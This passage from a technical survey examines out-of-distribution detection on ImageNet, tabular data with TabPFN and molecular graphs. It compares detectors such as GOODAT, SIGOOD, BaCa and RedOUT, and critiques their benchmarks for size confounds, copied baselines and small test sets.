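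Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a much harder test from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. An earlier project had re-examined the 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a valid class. Trained annotators checked these using image search and AI-generated descriptions, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. For example, one fish labelled "electric ray" was a Denison barb. These images went through the same collection process as the ID images, so style and source are of little help in telling the two apart.

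At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the best score on EVA02-L missed 65% of these images, compared with 17% for NINCO. The best method overall, a vision-language model with thousands of generated names for possible unknown objects, missed 51%. With the true names of the 522 unknown classes, the best model missed only 6%, so its embeddings contained most of the necessary information, but a detector without the right names could not use it. The test is deliberately extreme, since every image in it had already fooled a human labeller.

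### Rows with fixed columns

Each column of a table has the same meaning in every row, so a developer can measure what is normal for age or blood pressure, and how the two vary together, without a neural network. However, distances between rows depend on the units. For example, a 50-year-old patient who is 1.80 m tall might differ by 2 years from one stored patient of the same height, and by 30 cm from a second, shorter patient of the same age. The second patient is closer if height is in metres (0.3 against 2), but the first is closer if height is in centimetres (2 against 30). Dividing each column by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but a category such as blood group still has no natural distances.

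Many tabular models are ensembles of decision trees, which compare columns with cut-offs. If a tree's highest cut-off for age is 60, it sends patients aged 61 and 600 down the same branch, so its class probabilities can't reveal that 600 is a typing error. A density fitted to the age column would catch it. ODIN also can't get a useful gradient from trees, because a tiny change in a column usually crosses no cut-off and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

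*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested a wide range of uncertainty methods on electronic health records, using realistic and clinically relevant groups of patients as OOD cases. Almost none of the methods gave convincing results.

Whether a new group of patients counts as OOD depends on what the detector is meant to detect. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, point out that a medical benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues also treats new patient groups as OOD. They instead hold that a detector should accept new people, sellers or other "entities" if their rows belong to known classes, and flag only unknown classes.

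They tested this on 14 tables with TabPFN, a pretrained network for tabular data. Its weights stay fixed, and it predicts each new row by comparing it with a set of labelled rows called the context. In each table, the smallest class with at least 30 rows served as the unknown class and stayed out of the context. All the test rows, ID and OOD, came from entities that the context did not contain. The AUROCs are very different from those for ImageNet with a ResNet-50:

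| Score | ImageNet, near (%) | ImageNet, far (%) | 14 tables (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0 | 85.2 | 56.6 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 | 58.0 |
| Mahalanobis, on embeddings | 55.4 | 74.3 | 73.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, on embeddings | 71.1 | 90.2 | 67.5 |
| Mahalanobis, on raw columns | – | – | 71.2 |
| Nearest neighbour, on raw columns | – | – | 74.2 |

On the tables, a nearest-neighbour search that ignores the network did better than every standard score computed from it. On four of them, confidence had an AUROC between 13% and 24%, which means that TabPFN was usually more confident about the unknown class than about the known ones. The raw-column search reached 84–87% on three of these four. (The Mahalanobis score's weakness on ImageNet is not permanent, either. Versions that first scale the embeddings to length one were the best scores for most of the image classifiers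 in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*.)

New entities cause the other main type of error. On a table of hand gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures by familiar people and 0.51 for known gestures by new people. For the unknown gesture it was 0.76, so a threshold on confidence would flag the new people first. A random split hides this problem by putting the same people in the context and the test set. Random splits raised the apparent result for the Mahalanobis score on embeddings from 73.6% to 85.6%. Tree ensembles were less affected in a similar comparison, where new entities lowered the AUROC of confidence by 5.1 percentage points for CatBoost, a popular tree method, and by 8.5 for TabPFN.

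Wu and colleagues' detector, CCD, estimates how new entities score by making some artificially. It removes a group of entities from the context, scores their rows using the rest, and repeats this for up to five groups. The results show what scores to expect from known classes when the entity is new. CCD measures three distances and the confidence against these expected scores. It then combines them as

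s = (v + a u) / (1 + a),

where v is the combined distance, u is high when confidence is unusually low, and a is the share of removed rows that TabPFN still predicts with a confidence above 0.9. For a row with v = 2, which is far from the context, and u = −1, which is a confident prediction, the score is 1 if a = 0.5. If TabPFN is rarely confident about new entities, a is close to 0 and the score stays near 2. CCD had an average AUROC of 81.8%, the highest of the 17 detectors in the study, although its designers also built the benchmark.

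The same problem could arise with molecules if a chemical family corresponds to a seller or a patient. The solution is harder to apply here, because an ordinary graph network has no context that a family can be removed from. A developer can remove the family from the stored embeddings, but the network's weights still reflect it. The developer therefore has to hold out some families before training to measure how new ID families score.

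### Graphs have no columns

Each of Cai and colleagues' synthetic nodes had features with fixed meanings, like a row in a table. This gave the raw-feature density that beat the classifier an advantage it would lose on whole graphs. A whole graph has no such row, and comparing two adjacency matrices entry by entry doesn't work because the entries depend on the order of the nodes. Listing nitromethane's non-hydrogen atoms as O, O, N, C instead of C, N, O, O changes eight of the matrix's 16 entries, although the molecule is the same.

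One solution is to turn each graph into a row of counts, such as the numbers of atoms of each type, rings or fragments in a fingerprint. Tabular methods then apply, but they can detect only differences that the counts record. For example, trimethylamine has a nitrogen atom bonded to three carbons, while isopropylamine has a carbon bonded to two carbons and a nitrogen. Without hydrogens, both are stars of three carbons and one nitrogen, and they differ only in which atom is at the centre. Neither the atom counts nor the shape can distinguish them, but message passing can. The toy network gives trimethylamine the embedding (6, 0) and isopropylamine (8, 0).

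Features and structure can also shift together. Cai and colleagues give the example of a network whose nodes start to behave differently and also form new kinds of connections.

Another solution is to fit a density to the graphs themselves, which requires a separate generative model. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) did this for small molecules bound to proteins, including each atom's 3D position. They used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples and can estimate how likely a given example is. Seven of their nine test sets consisted of whole protein families that they kept out of the training data.

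The likelihoods ranked eight of the nine test sets as expected, but they were too high for an unfamiliar protein family with simple binding patterns, much as the CIFAR-10 density model's were for house numbers. Graber and colleagues corrected this by adding 18 measurements of the path the model takes between an example and pure noise, such as how direct the path is. The likelihoods also correlated with the errors of a separate model that predicts how tightly a molecule binds. The method leaves this binding model unchanged but requires training a second model to compute the likelihoods.

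### How size changes the score

Software usually resizes photographs to the same grid before classifying them, and every row of a table has the same number of columns. Graphs keep their different sizes, and with sum pooling, a graph's size directly affects the logits.

Several separate copies of nitromethane in one graph multiply the summed embedding by the number of copies. If the output layer is linear with no constant term (no bias), they multiply the logits by the same number:

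| Copies | Logits | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.73 | −2.31 |
| 2 | (4, 2) | 0.88 | −4.13 |
| 5 | (10, 5) | 0.99 | −10.01 |

The extra copies add no new chemistry, but they make the graph look more in-distribution on both scores. If the training set contained only single molecules, the graph with five copies is the one least like the training data. With mean pooling, the confidence and energy would be 0.73 and −2.31 in every row, so neither score could be used to detect the extra copies.

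The effect on energy can go the other way. Doubling logits of (−2, −1) raises the energy from 0.69 to 1.87, so the larger graph looks more OOD, even though its confidence still rises. The relationship is less exact in a real network, which has biases, and large molecules are not copies of small ones. But summing over more atoms still tends to produce larger numbers. If the OOD molecules in a test are mostly smaller than the ID ones, energy might separate them by size alone. Computing the AUROC of the atom count is an easy check.

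### One strange atom in a large molecule

Pooling also dilutes local novelty. Suppose each atom contributes one number to the embedding, and these numbers vary independently from atom to atom with a standard deviation of 1. All graphs have the same size, and each OOD graph contains one atom whose number is 5 higher than usual. If the numbers follow normal distributions, the AUROC of the pooled value depends on the number of atoms:

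| Atoms in each graph | AUROC after pooling |
|---|---|
| 10 | 87% |
| 50 | 69% |
| 200 | 60% |

Sum and mean pooling give the same AUROCs here. The mean shrinks the unusual atom's contribution to 5/n in a graph of n atoms. The sum keeps it at 5, but random variation in the sum grows with the square root of n. Scoring the atoms separately and taking the highest score would give an AUROC above 98% in all three rows. This would work less well on real molecules, because ID molecules also contain rare atoms, and any one of them can raise the maximum.

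In images, too, an unfamiliar object may fill only part of the picture. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested seven logit-based scores on eight vision-language models. The only score that also examined separate patches of each image missed the fewest OOD images for four of the models.

### Smaller encoders and smaller tests

Every colour photograph has the same red, green and blue channels, so one encoder can learn from photographs of almost anything. DINOv3-7B, one of the encoders in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, trained on about 1.7 billion images. Its best score missed 64% of the mislabelled images, compared with 80% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. Graphs have no such common format. Chemists have pretrained neural networks for molecules, but a model whose feature columns stand for atom types can't process a graph of payments.

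Test sets for graphs are also small. A miss rate measured on n independent OOD inputs at a fixed threshold has a standard error of at most 1/(2√n). The 95% margin of error is therefore under four percentage points for the 655 mislabelled images, but can be as large as nine points for the 113 OOD graphs in SIGOOD's Esol/MUV test. Researchers who work on tables can average over many datasets. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,446 tables for outlier detection, though that task involves no fixed classifier. GOODAT's tests used ten pairs of graph datasets.

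These margins assume independent samples, but linked nodes are not independent. Suppose 1,000 test nodes form 100 clusters of ten, and scores within a cluster have a correlation of 0.5. Their average score is then about as uncertain as the average over 180 independent nodes. Splitting the nodes at random also places many test nodes next to training nodes, much as splitting a table at random puts the same sellers in both the training and test sets.

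## How well do the detectors work, and what do the tests measure?

GOODAT, SIGOOD, RedOUT and BaCa can be compared side by side because they have all been tested on the same pairs of datasets. The protocol comes from GOOD-D, a 2023 detector by Liu, Ding and colleagues that trains its own graph network from scratch. Of the ten pairs, eight contain molecules, one contains proteins and one contains social networks. The first dataset in each pair is ID and the second is OOD. The network trains on 90% of the ID graphs, and the test set consists of the other 10% plus an equal number of OOD graphs.

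Most of the molecules come from drug research and toxicology. BZR, for example, contains molecules that bind to benzodiazepine receptors, and COX2 contains molecules that inhibit an enzyme involved in inflammation. In the social-network pair, IMDB-M and IMDB-B, each graph links actors who worked together on films.

The table gives AUROCs in per cent, averaged over five runs for the test-time methods. The Mahalanobis column uses embeddings from a fixed encoder trained with GraphCL, which trains a network, without labels, to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same graph. GOOD-D doesn't keep a network fixed and is included for comparison. Hou and colleagues list both sets of figures in the RedOUT paper.

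| ID/OOD pair | Test graphs of each kind | Mahalanobis | GOODAT | SIGOOD | BaCa | RedOUT | GOOD-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BZR/COX2 | 41 | 83.64 | 82.16 | 87.36 | 94.23 | 95.06 | 94.99 |
| PTC-MR/MUTAG | 35 | 73.03 | 81.84 | 85.70 | 86.53 | 94.45 | 81.21 |
| AIDS/DHFR | 200 | 93.75 | 96.43 | 97.38 | 99.86 | 99.98 | 99.07 |
| ENZYMES/PROTEINS | 60 | 52.87 | 66.29 | 67.88 | 67.10 | 66.75 | 61.84 |
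| IMDB-M/IMDB-B | 150 | 79.09 | 79.03 | – | 80.93 | 79.54 | 79.94 |
| Tox21/SIDER | 784 | 58.30 | 68.92 | 69.97 | 69.82 | 71.67 | 66.50 |
| FreeSolv/ToxCast | 65 | 60.31 | 68.83 | 68.89 | 83.12 | 92.97 | 80.13 |
| BBBP/BACE | 204 | 75.72 | 77.07 | – | 93.11 | 92.60 | 82.91 |
| ClinTox/LIPO | 148 | 51.58 | 62.46 | 71.33 | 82.57 | 86.56 | 69.18 |
| Esol/MUV | 113 | 78.73 | 85.91 | 87.72 | 95.31 | 95.00 | 91.52 |

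RedOUT has the highest average over the ten pairs, at 87.5%, followed by BaCa at 85.3%, GOOD-D at 80.7%, GOODAT at 76.9% and the Mahalanobis score at 70.7%. SIGOOD averages 79.5% on its eight pairs, and GOODAT averages 76.6% on the same eight.

Some of these differences would matter a lot in practice. On ClinTox/LIPO, GOODAT has an AUROC of 62% and RedOUT has 87%. If ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, GOODAT would catch 12% of OOD graphs at a 5% false-alarm rate, and RedOUT would catch 47%. On ENZYMES/PROTEINS, however, every test-time method has an AUROC between 66% and 68%.

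### When a plain distance does as well

The Mahalanobis score on a fixed encoder beats GOODAT by 1.5 percentage points on BZR/COX2 and practically ties with it on the social-network pair. Embeddings from InfoGraph, another encoder trained without labels, do better on both pairs. Their AUROC is 86.1% on BZR/COX2 and 81.4% on the social networks, where it is higher than that of any test-time method in the table.

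The Mahalanobis distance also compares well with AAGOD, which learns edge strengths from training graphs. AAGOD has published results on five of the pairs, and the better of its two versions is behind the Mahalanobis distance on three of them, including by 16 points on the social networks.

But the distance is unreliable. With GraphCL embeddings, it is close to chance on ClinTox/LIPO and ENZYMES/PROTEINS. On PTC-MR/MUTAG, it reaches 73.0% with GraphCL but only 50.8% with InfoGraph, so a user would have to choose the right encoder without OOD labels. Unlike GOODAT, it also needs ID embeddings to measure from.

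Wang and colleagues suggest that GOODAT falls behind on these two pairs because their graphs have many edges, which makes it harder to extract a compact subgraph. This explanation fits the social networks, which have about five edges per node, but not BZR and COX2, which have 1.07 and 1.05, about the same as the other molecule datasets.

Beating the weakest baselines in these papers is probably little evidence for a new method. These baselines combine a graph kernel, which measures the similarity of two graphs by comparing their local patterns, with a standard outlier detector. Their average AUROCs lie between 49.5% and 51.7%, and they perform at chance even on AIDS/DHFR, where several learned methods exceed 99%. One of the kernels compares counts of Weisfeiler–Lehman colours, which should differ between datasets that are so easy to separate. The poor results may therefore come from how the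 detectors used the kernels.

### Copied figures and different encoders

All four papers report the same row of results for GOODAT, to the second decimal. The later papers copied this row and most of their other baseline results, so the match isn't an independent reproduction. Wang and colleagues likewise took AAGOD's figures from the AAGOD paper because AAGOD's code wasn't available. The four papers come from only two groups. Luzhi Wang is the first author of the GOODAT and SIGOOD papers, and Yue Hou is the first author of the other two.

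Copying makes it hard to separate a method from its encoder. RedOUT and BaCa both start from a five-layer Graph Isomorphism Network trained using GOOD-D's method. The network learns to match each graph with a second view that describes every node by its position in the graph. This training loss is itself a good OOD score. In the BaCa paper, Hou and colleagues report that the encoder's score without dictionaries beats the published GOODAT results on five of the ten pairs and averages 79.2%, compared with 76.9% for GOODAT.

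That average may be too low, because the table lists the same uncalibrated score, 77.62 ± 1.31, for both FreeSolv/ToxCast and Esol/MUV, which looks like a copying error. Without Esol/MUV, the dictionaries raise the average AUROC by 4.8 points and help on all nine remaining pairs. So learning at test time seems to improve the score in these tests, but BaCa's lead over GOODAT comes partly from a better starting point. Running GOODAT's masks on BaCa's encoder would show how much of the lead that explains.

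The choice of competitor also affects the reported gains. The BaCa paper's figures for "GOOD-D" match those the RedOUT paper lists for a simplified version of GOOD-D. The full version does better on nine of the ten pairs. On BZR/COX2 it scores 94.99%, which puts BaCa 0.76 points behind instead of 1.23 points ahead, as the BaCa paper reports.

RedOUT's headline gain is 17.4 points over the best competitor on ClinTox/LIPO, but that comparison leaves out SEGO, an earlier detector by the same group. SEGO also simplifies graphs by minimising structural entropy, but it trains its network from scratch. In an appendix, Hou and colleagues report that SEGO scores 78.99% on this pair, which reduces RedOUT's gain to 7.6 points. On FreeSolv/ToxCast, the gain falls from 12.8 points to 2.0. SEGO beats RedOUT on BZR/COX2 and the social networks. RedOUT does better on the other eight pairs while keeping its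 encoder fixed, which is a respectable result, but its lead is much smaller than in the main table.

The papers also report gains in different units. *From Subtle to Significant* reports that SIGOOD improves on GOODAT by 14.20% on ClinTox/LIPO. This is a relative increase, from 62.46 to 71.33, or 8.9 percentage points. The RedOUT paper gives its gains in percentage points.

A shared benchmark that runs every method under the same conditions would avoid most of these problems. UB-GOLD, published in 2025, covers 18 methods and 35 datasets in four scenarios of graph anomaly and OOD detection. *From Subtle to Significant* takes its datasets from UB-GOLD but still uses the baseline figures from the original papers.

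### How precise is an AUROC from 82 graphs?

The BZR/COX2 test set contains 41 ID graphs and 41 OOD graphs. If one OOD graph moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUROC would fall by 1/41, or 2.4 points. SIGOOD's 5.2-point lead over GOODAT on this dataset pair is therefore equivalent to about two graphs moving that far.

Hanley and McNeil published a standard approximation for the uncertainty in 1982. With n graphs of each kind and an AUROC of A, the squared standard error is

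SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²,

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) estimates the probability that two random OOD graphs both score above the same ID graph, and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) estimates the probability that one OOD graph scores above two random ID graphs. For GOODAT on BZR/COX2, A is 0.8216, Q₁ is 0.697 and Q₂ is 0.741, so the standard error is 4.7 points. A 95% interval runs from about 73% to 91%.

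The standard error for GOODAT is 5.1 points on PTC-MR/MUTAG, 4.9 on ENZYMES/PROTEINS and 4.6 on FreeSolv/ToxCast. It is 1.3 points on Tox21/SIDER and 1.0 on AIDS/DHFR, which have larger test sets.

These uncertainties are much larger than the ones printed in the papers. Wang and colleagues give GOODAT's result on BZR/COX2 as 82.16 ± 0.15, with the standard deviation taken over five runs. If each run had used a new sample of test graphs, the results would have varied by several points, so the runs must have shared most or all of their test graphs. The ± 0.15 reflects random differences between runs and doesn't cover the chance that another 82 molecules would have been easier or harder.

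Comparing two detectors on the same graphs is more precise than comparing them on separate samples, because a difficult molecule tends to lower both results. The gain in precision depends on the correlation between the errors in the two AUROCs. If the correlation is 0.5, the difference between SIGOOD and GOODAT on BZR/COX2 has a standard error of 4.4 points, so a lead of 5.2 points could easily be due to chance. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 for the lead to be significant at the usual 5% level. Publishing both detectors' scores for every test graph would let readers calculate the correlation.

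Other differences are too large to dismiss. On BZR/COX2, RedOUT leads GOODAT by 12.9 points, which is more than twice the standard error of the difference even if the errors in the two scores are unrelated.

Small leads can be stronger evidence when they recur across datasets. SIGOOD beats GOODAT on all eight of their shared pairs, which would have a 1-in-256 chance of happening if each method were equally likely to win each pair. However, this calculation assumes that the researchers tuned both methods equally well. For at least two pairs, SIGOOD's main result is also the best result from a search over its settings, and choosing settings by their test results can produce a small lead on every dataset.

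BaCa's results show how much settings can matter. The main experiment draws λ, the number that mixes two graphons, at random from 0.01 to 1 and reaches an AUROC of 94.23% on BZR/COX2. Hou and colleagues also split this range into five narrower ones and tested each. These scored between 92.71% and 92.95%, no better than the encoder without any dictionaries. On ClinTox/LIPO they scored between 79.6% and 80.1%, compared with 82.57% in the main experiment. The full range might score higher because it produces more varied examples, or some other setting might have differed between the experiments. Either way, a difference of one or two points between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

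### Learning from the test set

Wang and colleagues train GOODAT on the test set itself, without the ID and OOD labels. This fits a method meant to learn from incoming graphs, but it means the test measures how well GOODAT ranks graphs it has already learned from. The test doesn't measure how well a detector with saved masks, prompts or dictionaries would do on the next batch.

The equal mix of ID and OOD graphs is a bigger concern. The mix doesn't affect the AUROC of a fixed score, but it can affect the AUROC of a score learned from the batch. For example, BaCa fills its OOD dictionary from the graphs that its initial score marks as OOD. If this score marked 80% of OOD graphs and 5% of ID graphs, 94% of the marked graphs would be OOD in a balanced test. If only one graph in a hundred were OOD, the figure would be 14%, and the dictionaries could make false alarms more likely for ID graphs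 with unusually high scores. The balanced results therefore can't be applied to a laboratory where unfamiliar molecules are rare. Repeating the tests with OOD shares of 10% and 1% would be a simple way to measure the effect, but the small datasets have too few ID graphs for this, since a 1% share with 41 ID graphs is less than one OOD graph.

Graphs that arrive one at a time are an even harder case for RedOUT, because its contrastive loss is undefined without other graphs to compare with. The benchmark doesn't cover this case, because it provides the whole test set at once.

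### Could the number of nodes explain the results?

A detector can separate two datasets by any difference between them, including one of no chemical interest. The simplest candidate is size. The RedOUT paper lists the average number of nodes for nine of the ten pairs:

| ID/OOD pair | Average nodes, ID | Average nodes, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| FreeSolv/ToxCast | 8.7 | 18.8 |
| Esol/MUV | 13.3 | 24.2 |
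| Tox21/SIDER | 18.6 | 33.6 |
| IMDB-M/IMDB-B | 13.0 (listed as 18.0) | 19.8 |
| BBBP/BACE | 24.1 | 34.1 |
| PTC-MR/MUTAG | 14.3 | 17.9 |
| ENZYMES/PROTEINS | 32.6 | 39.1 |
| BZR/COX2 | 35.8 | 41.2 |
| ClinTox/LIPO | 26.2 | 27.0 |

(The listed figure for IMDB-M is probably a misprint. The same table gives an average of 65.93 edges per graph and 5.07 edges per node, which implies 13.0 nodes.)

In all nine pairs, the OOD graphs are larger on average, so a score that rises with graph size would tend to be higher for them even if it contained no other information. This matters for GOODAT because part of its score may measure graph size when the network uses sum pooling.

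How well the node count would separate two datasets depends on the spread of the counts as well as their averages. On Esol/MUV, the means differ by 11 atoms. If the counts were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 atoms in both datasets, counting atoms would give an AUROC of 83%, and if the standard deviation were 6, the AUROC would be 90%. GOODAT reaches 86% and RedOUT 95%. On Tox21/SIDER, again assuming normal distributions, even a standard deviation of 15 atoms would give 76%, which is higher than every result in the main table. However, a few very large drugs may be raising SIDER's average, so the actual counts are needed to determine how well counting atoms would work.

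The average molecule sizes in ClinTox and LIPO differ by less than one atom, so size alone would give an AUROC of only 53% if the standard deviation were 8 atoms. RedOUT's 87% on this pair is therefore more impressive than its 95% on Esol/MUV, unless ClinTox and LIPO differ in some other simple way, such as how much their molecules vary in size or which types of atom they contain.

Hou and colleagues tested one simple property, structural entropy, on its own. They used the middle 95% of its values in the ID training graphs as the range for detecting OOD test graphs. The AUROC was 68% on PTC-MR/MUTAG but between 45% and 55% on the other pairs with a legible comparison in their results, including 52% on Esol/MUV. Structural entropy usually rises with the number of nodes, so these results might seem to rule out size as an explanation.

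Checking only whether a graph's node or edge count falls inside a range probably understates how well size separates OOD from ID graphs, because it treats all the graphs inside the range as tied. Suppose that OOD values are one standard deviation higher than ID values. Ranking graphs by the value itself gives an AUROC of 76%. Flagging everything outside the middle 95% catches only 17% of OOD graphs, with 5% false alarms, and gives an AUROC of 56%. A fair check would rank the test graphs by node count, and separately by edge count, and report both AUROCs next to those of the detectors.

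Atom types need a similar check. The paper lists nine features per node for the five pairs from the Open Graph Benchmark, a public collection of graph datasets, but only one for BZR/COX2, PTC-MR/MUTAG and the protein and social-network pairs. If that feature is a constant, the network receives no atom types and must rely on structure. If it encodes atom type, someone should confirm that both datasets in the pair use the same code. Otherwise carbon could be 0 in one dataset and 5 in the other, and a detector could succeed by picking up the difference in coding.

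### New classes within one dataset

Testing within a single dataset removes some of these shortcuts. The GOOD-D protocol includes such tests under the name "anomaly detection". The network trains on graphs from one class, and the detector has to flag graphs from another class in the same dataset, usually the smaller class. This is close to what OOD detection research calls a semantic shift, with the data source held constant.

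GOODAT does worse here, with an average AUROC of 66% over 15 datasets, compared with 77% on the ten pairs. Its AUROC is below 50% on NCI1 and COLLAB. For BZR, it is 82% when the OOD graphs come from COX2 but 65% when they come from the other class in BZR. SIGOOD falls from 87% to 75% and RedOUT from 95% to 90%.

Not every score drops. With ENZYMES as the ID dataset, GOODAT falls from 66% to 52%, but SIGOOD rises from 68% to 77% and RedOUT from 67% to 78%. One possible reason for the rises is that telling apart two classes in one dataset is easier than telling ENZYMES from PROTEINS. PROTEINS also contains enzymes, so some of the graphs labelled OOD in that pair belong to the same population as the ID graphs. If a fifth of the OOD graphs were indistinguishable from ID graphs, even a detector that separated the rest perfectly would have an AUROC of only 90%.

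The share of OOD graphs also varies between these tests, from 17% of the test set for ENZYMES and 20% for AIDS to 79% for BZR. RedOUT's 78% on ENZYMES shows that it can work when OOD graphs are in the minority, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of their share, because the type of OOD graph also changes between tests. Some of the test sets are tiny. BZR has only 17 ID graphs and 64 OOD graphs, so GOODAT's result there has a standard error of about 7 points.

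### Running time

Hou and colleagues ran GOODAT's code to compare its speed with RedOUT's, but took its AUROCs from the original paper. On the 82 graphs of BZR/COX2, GOODAT took 6.9 seconds and RedOUT took 7.5 seconds, plus 0.14 seconds to build the coding trees. On the 300 social-network graphs, GOODAT took 0.87 seconds and RedOUT took 0.28. GOODAT fits a mask entry to every edge, so it needs more computation as the number of edges grows, while the size of RedOUT's tree encoder stays the same.

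GOOD-D took 323 seconds on BZR/COX2. Training the fixed encoder that RedOUT relies on took 53 seconds, so RedOUT would be several times faster than GOOD-D even if the user had to train the encoder first. The Mahalanobis score took 28 seconds, almost all of which was presumably spent training GraphCL, because computing the distances for 82 embeddings takes a fraction of a second. The score is therefore far faster than either test-time method for someone who already has a trained network and its ID statistics.
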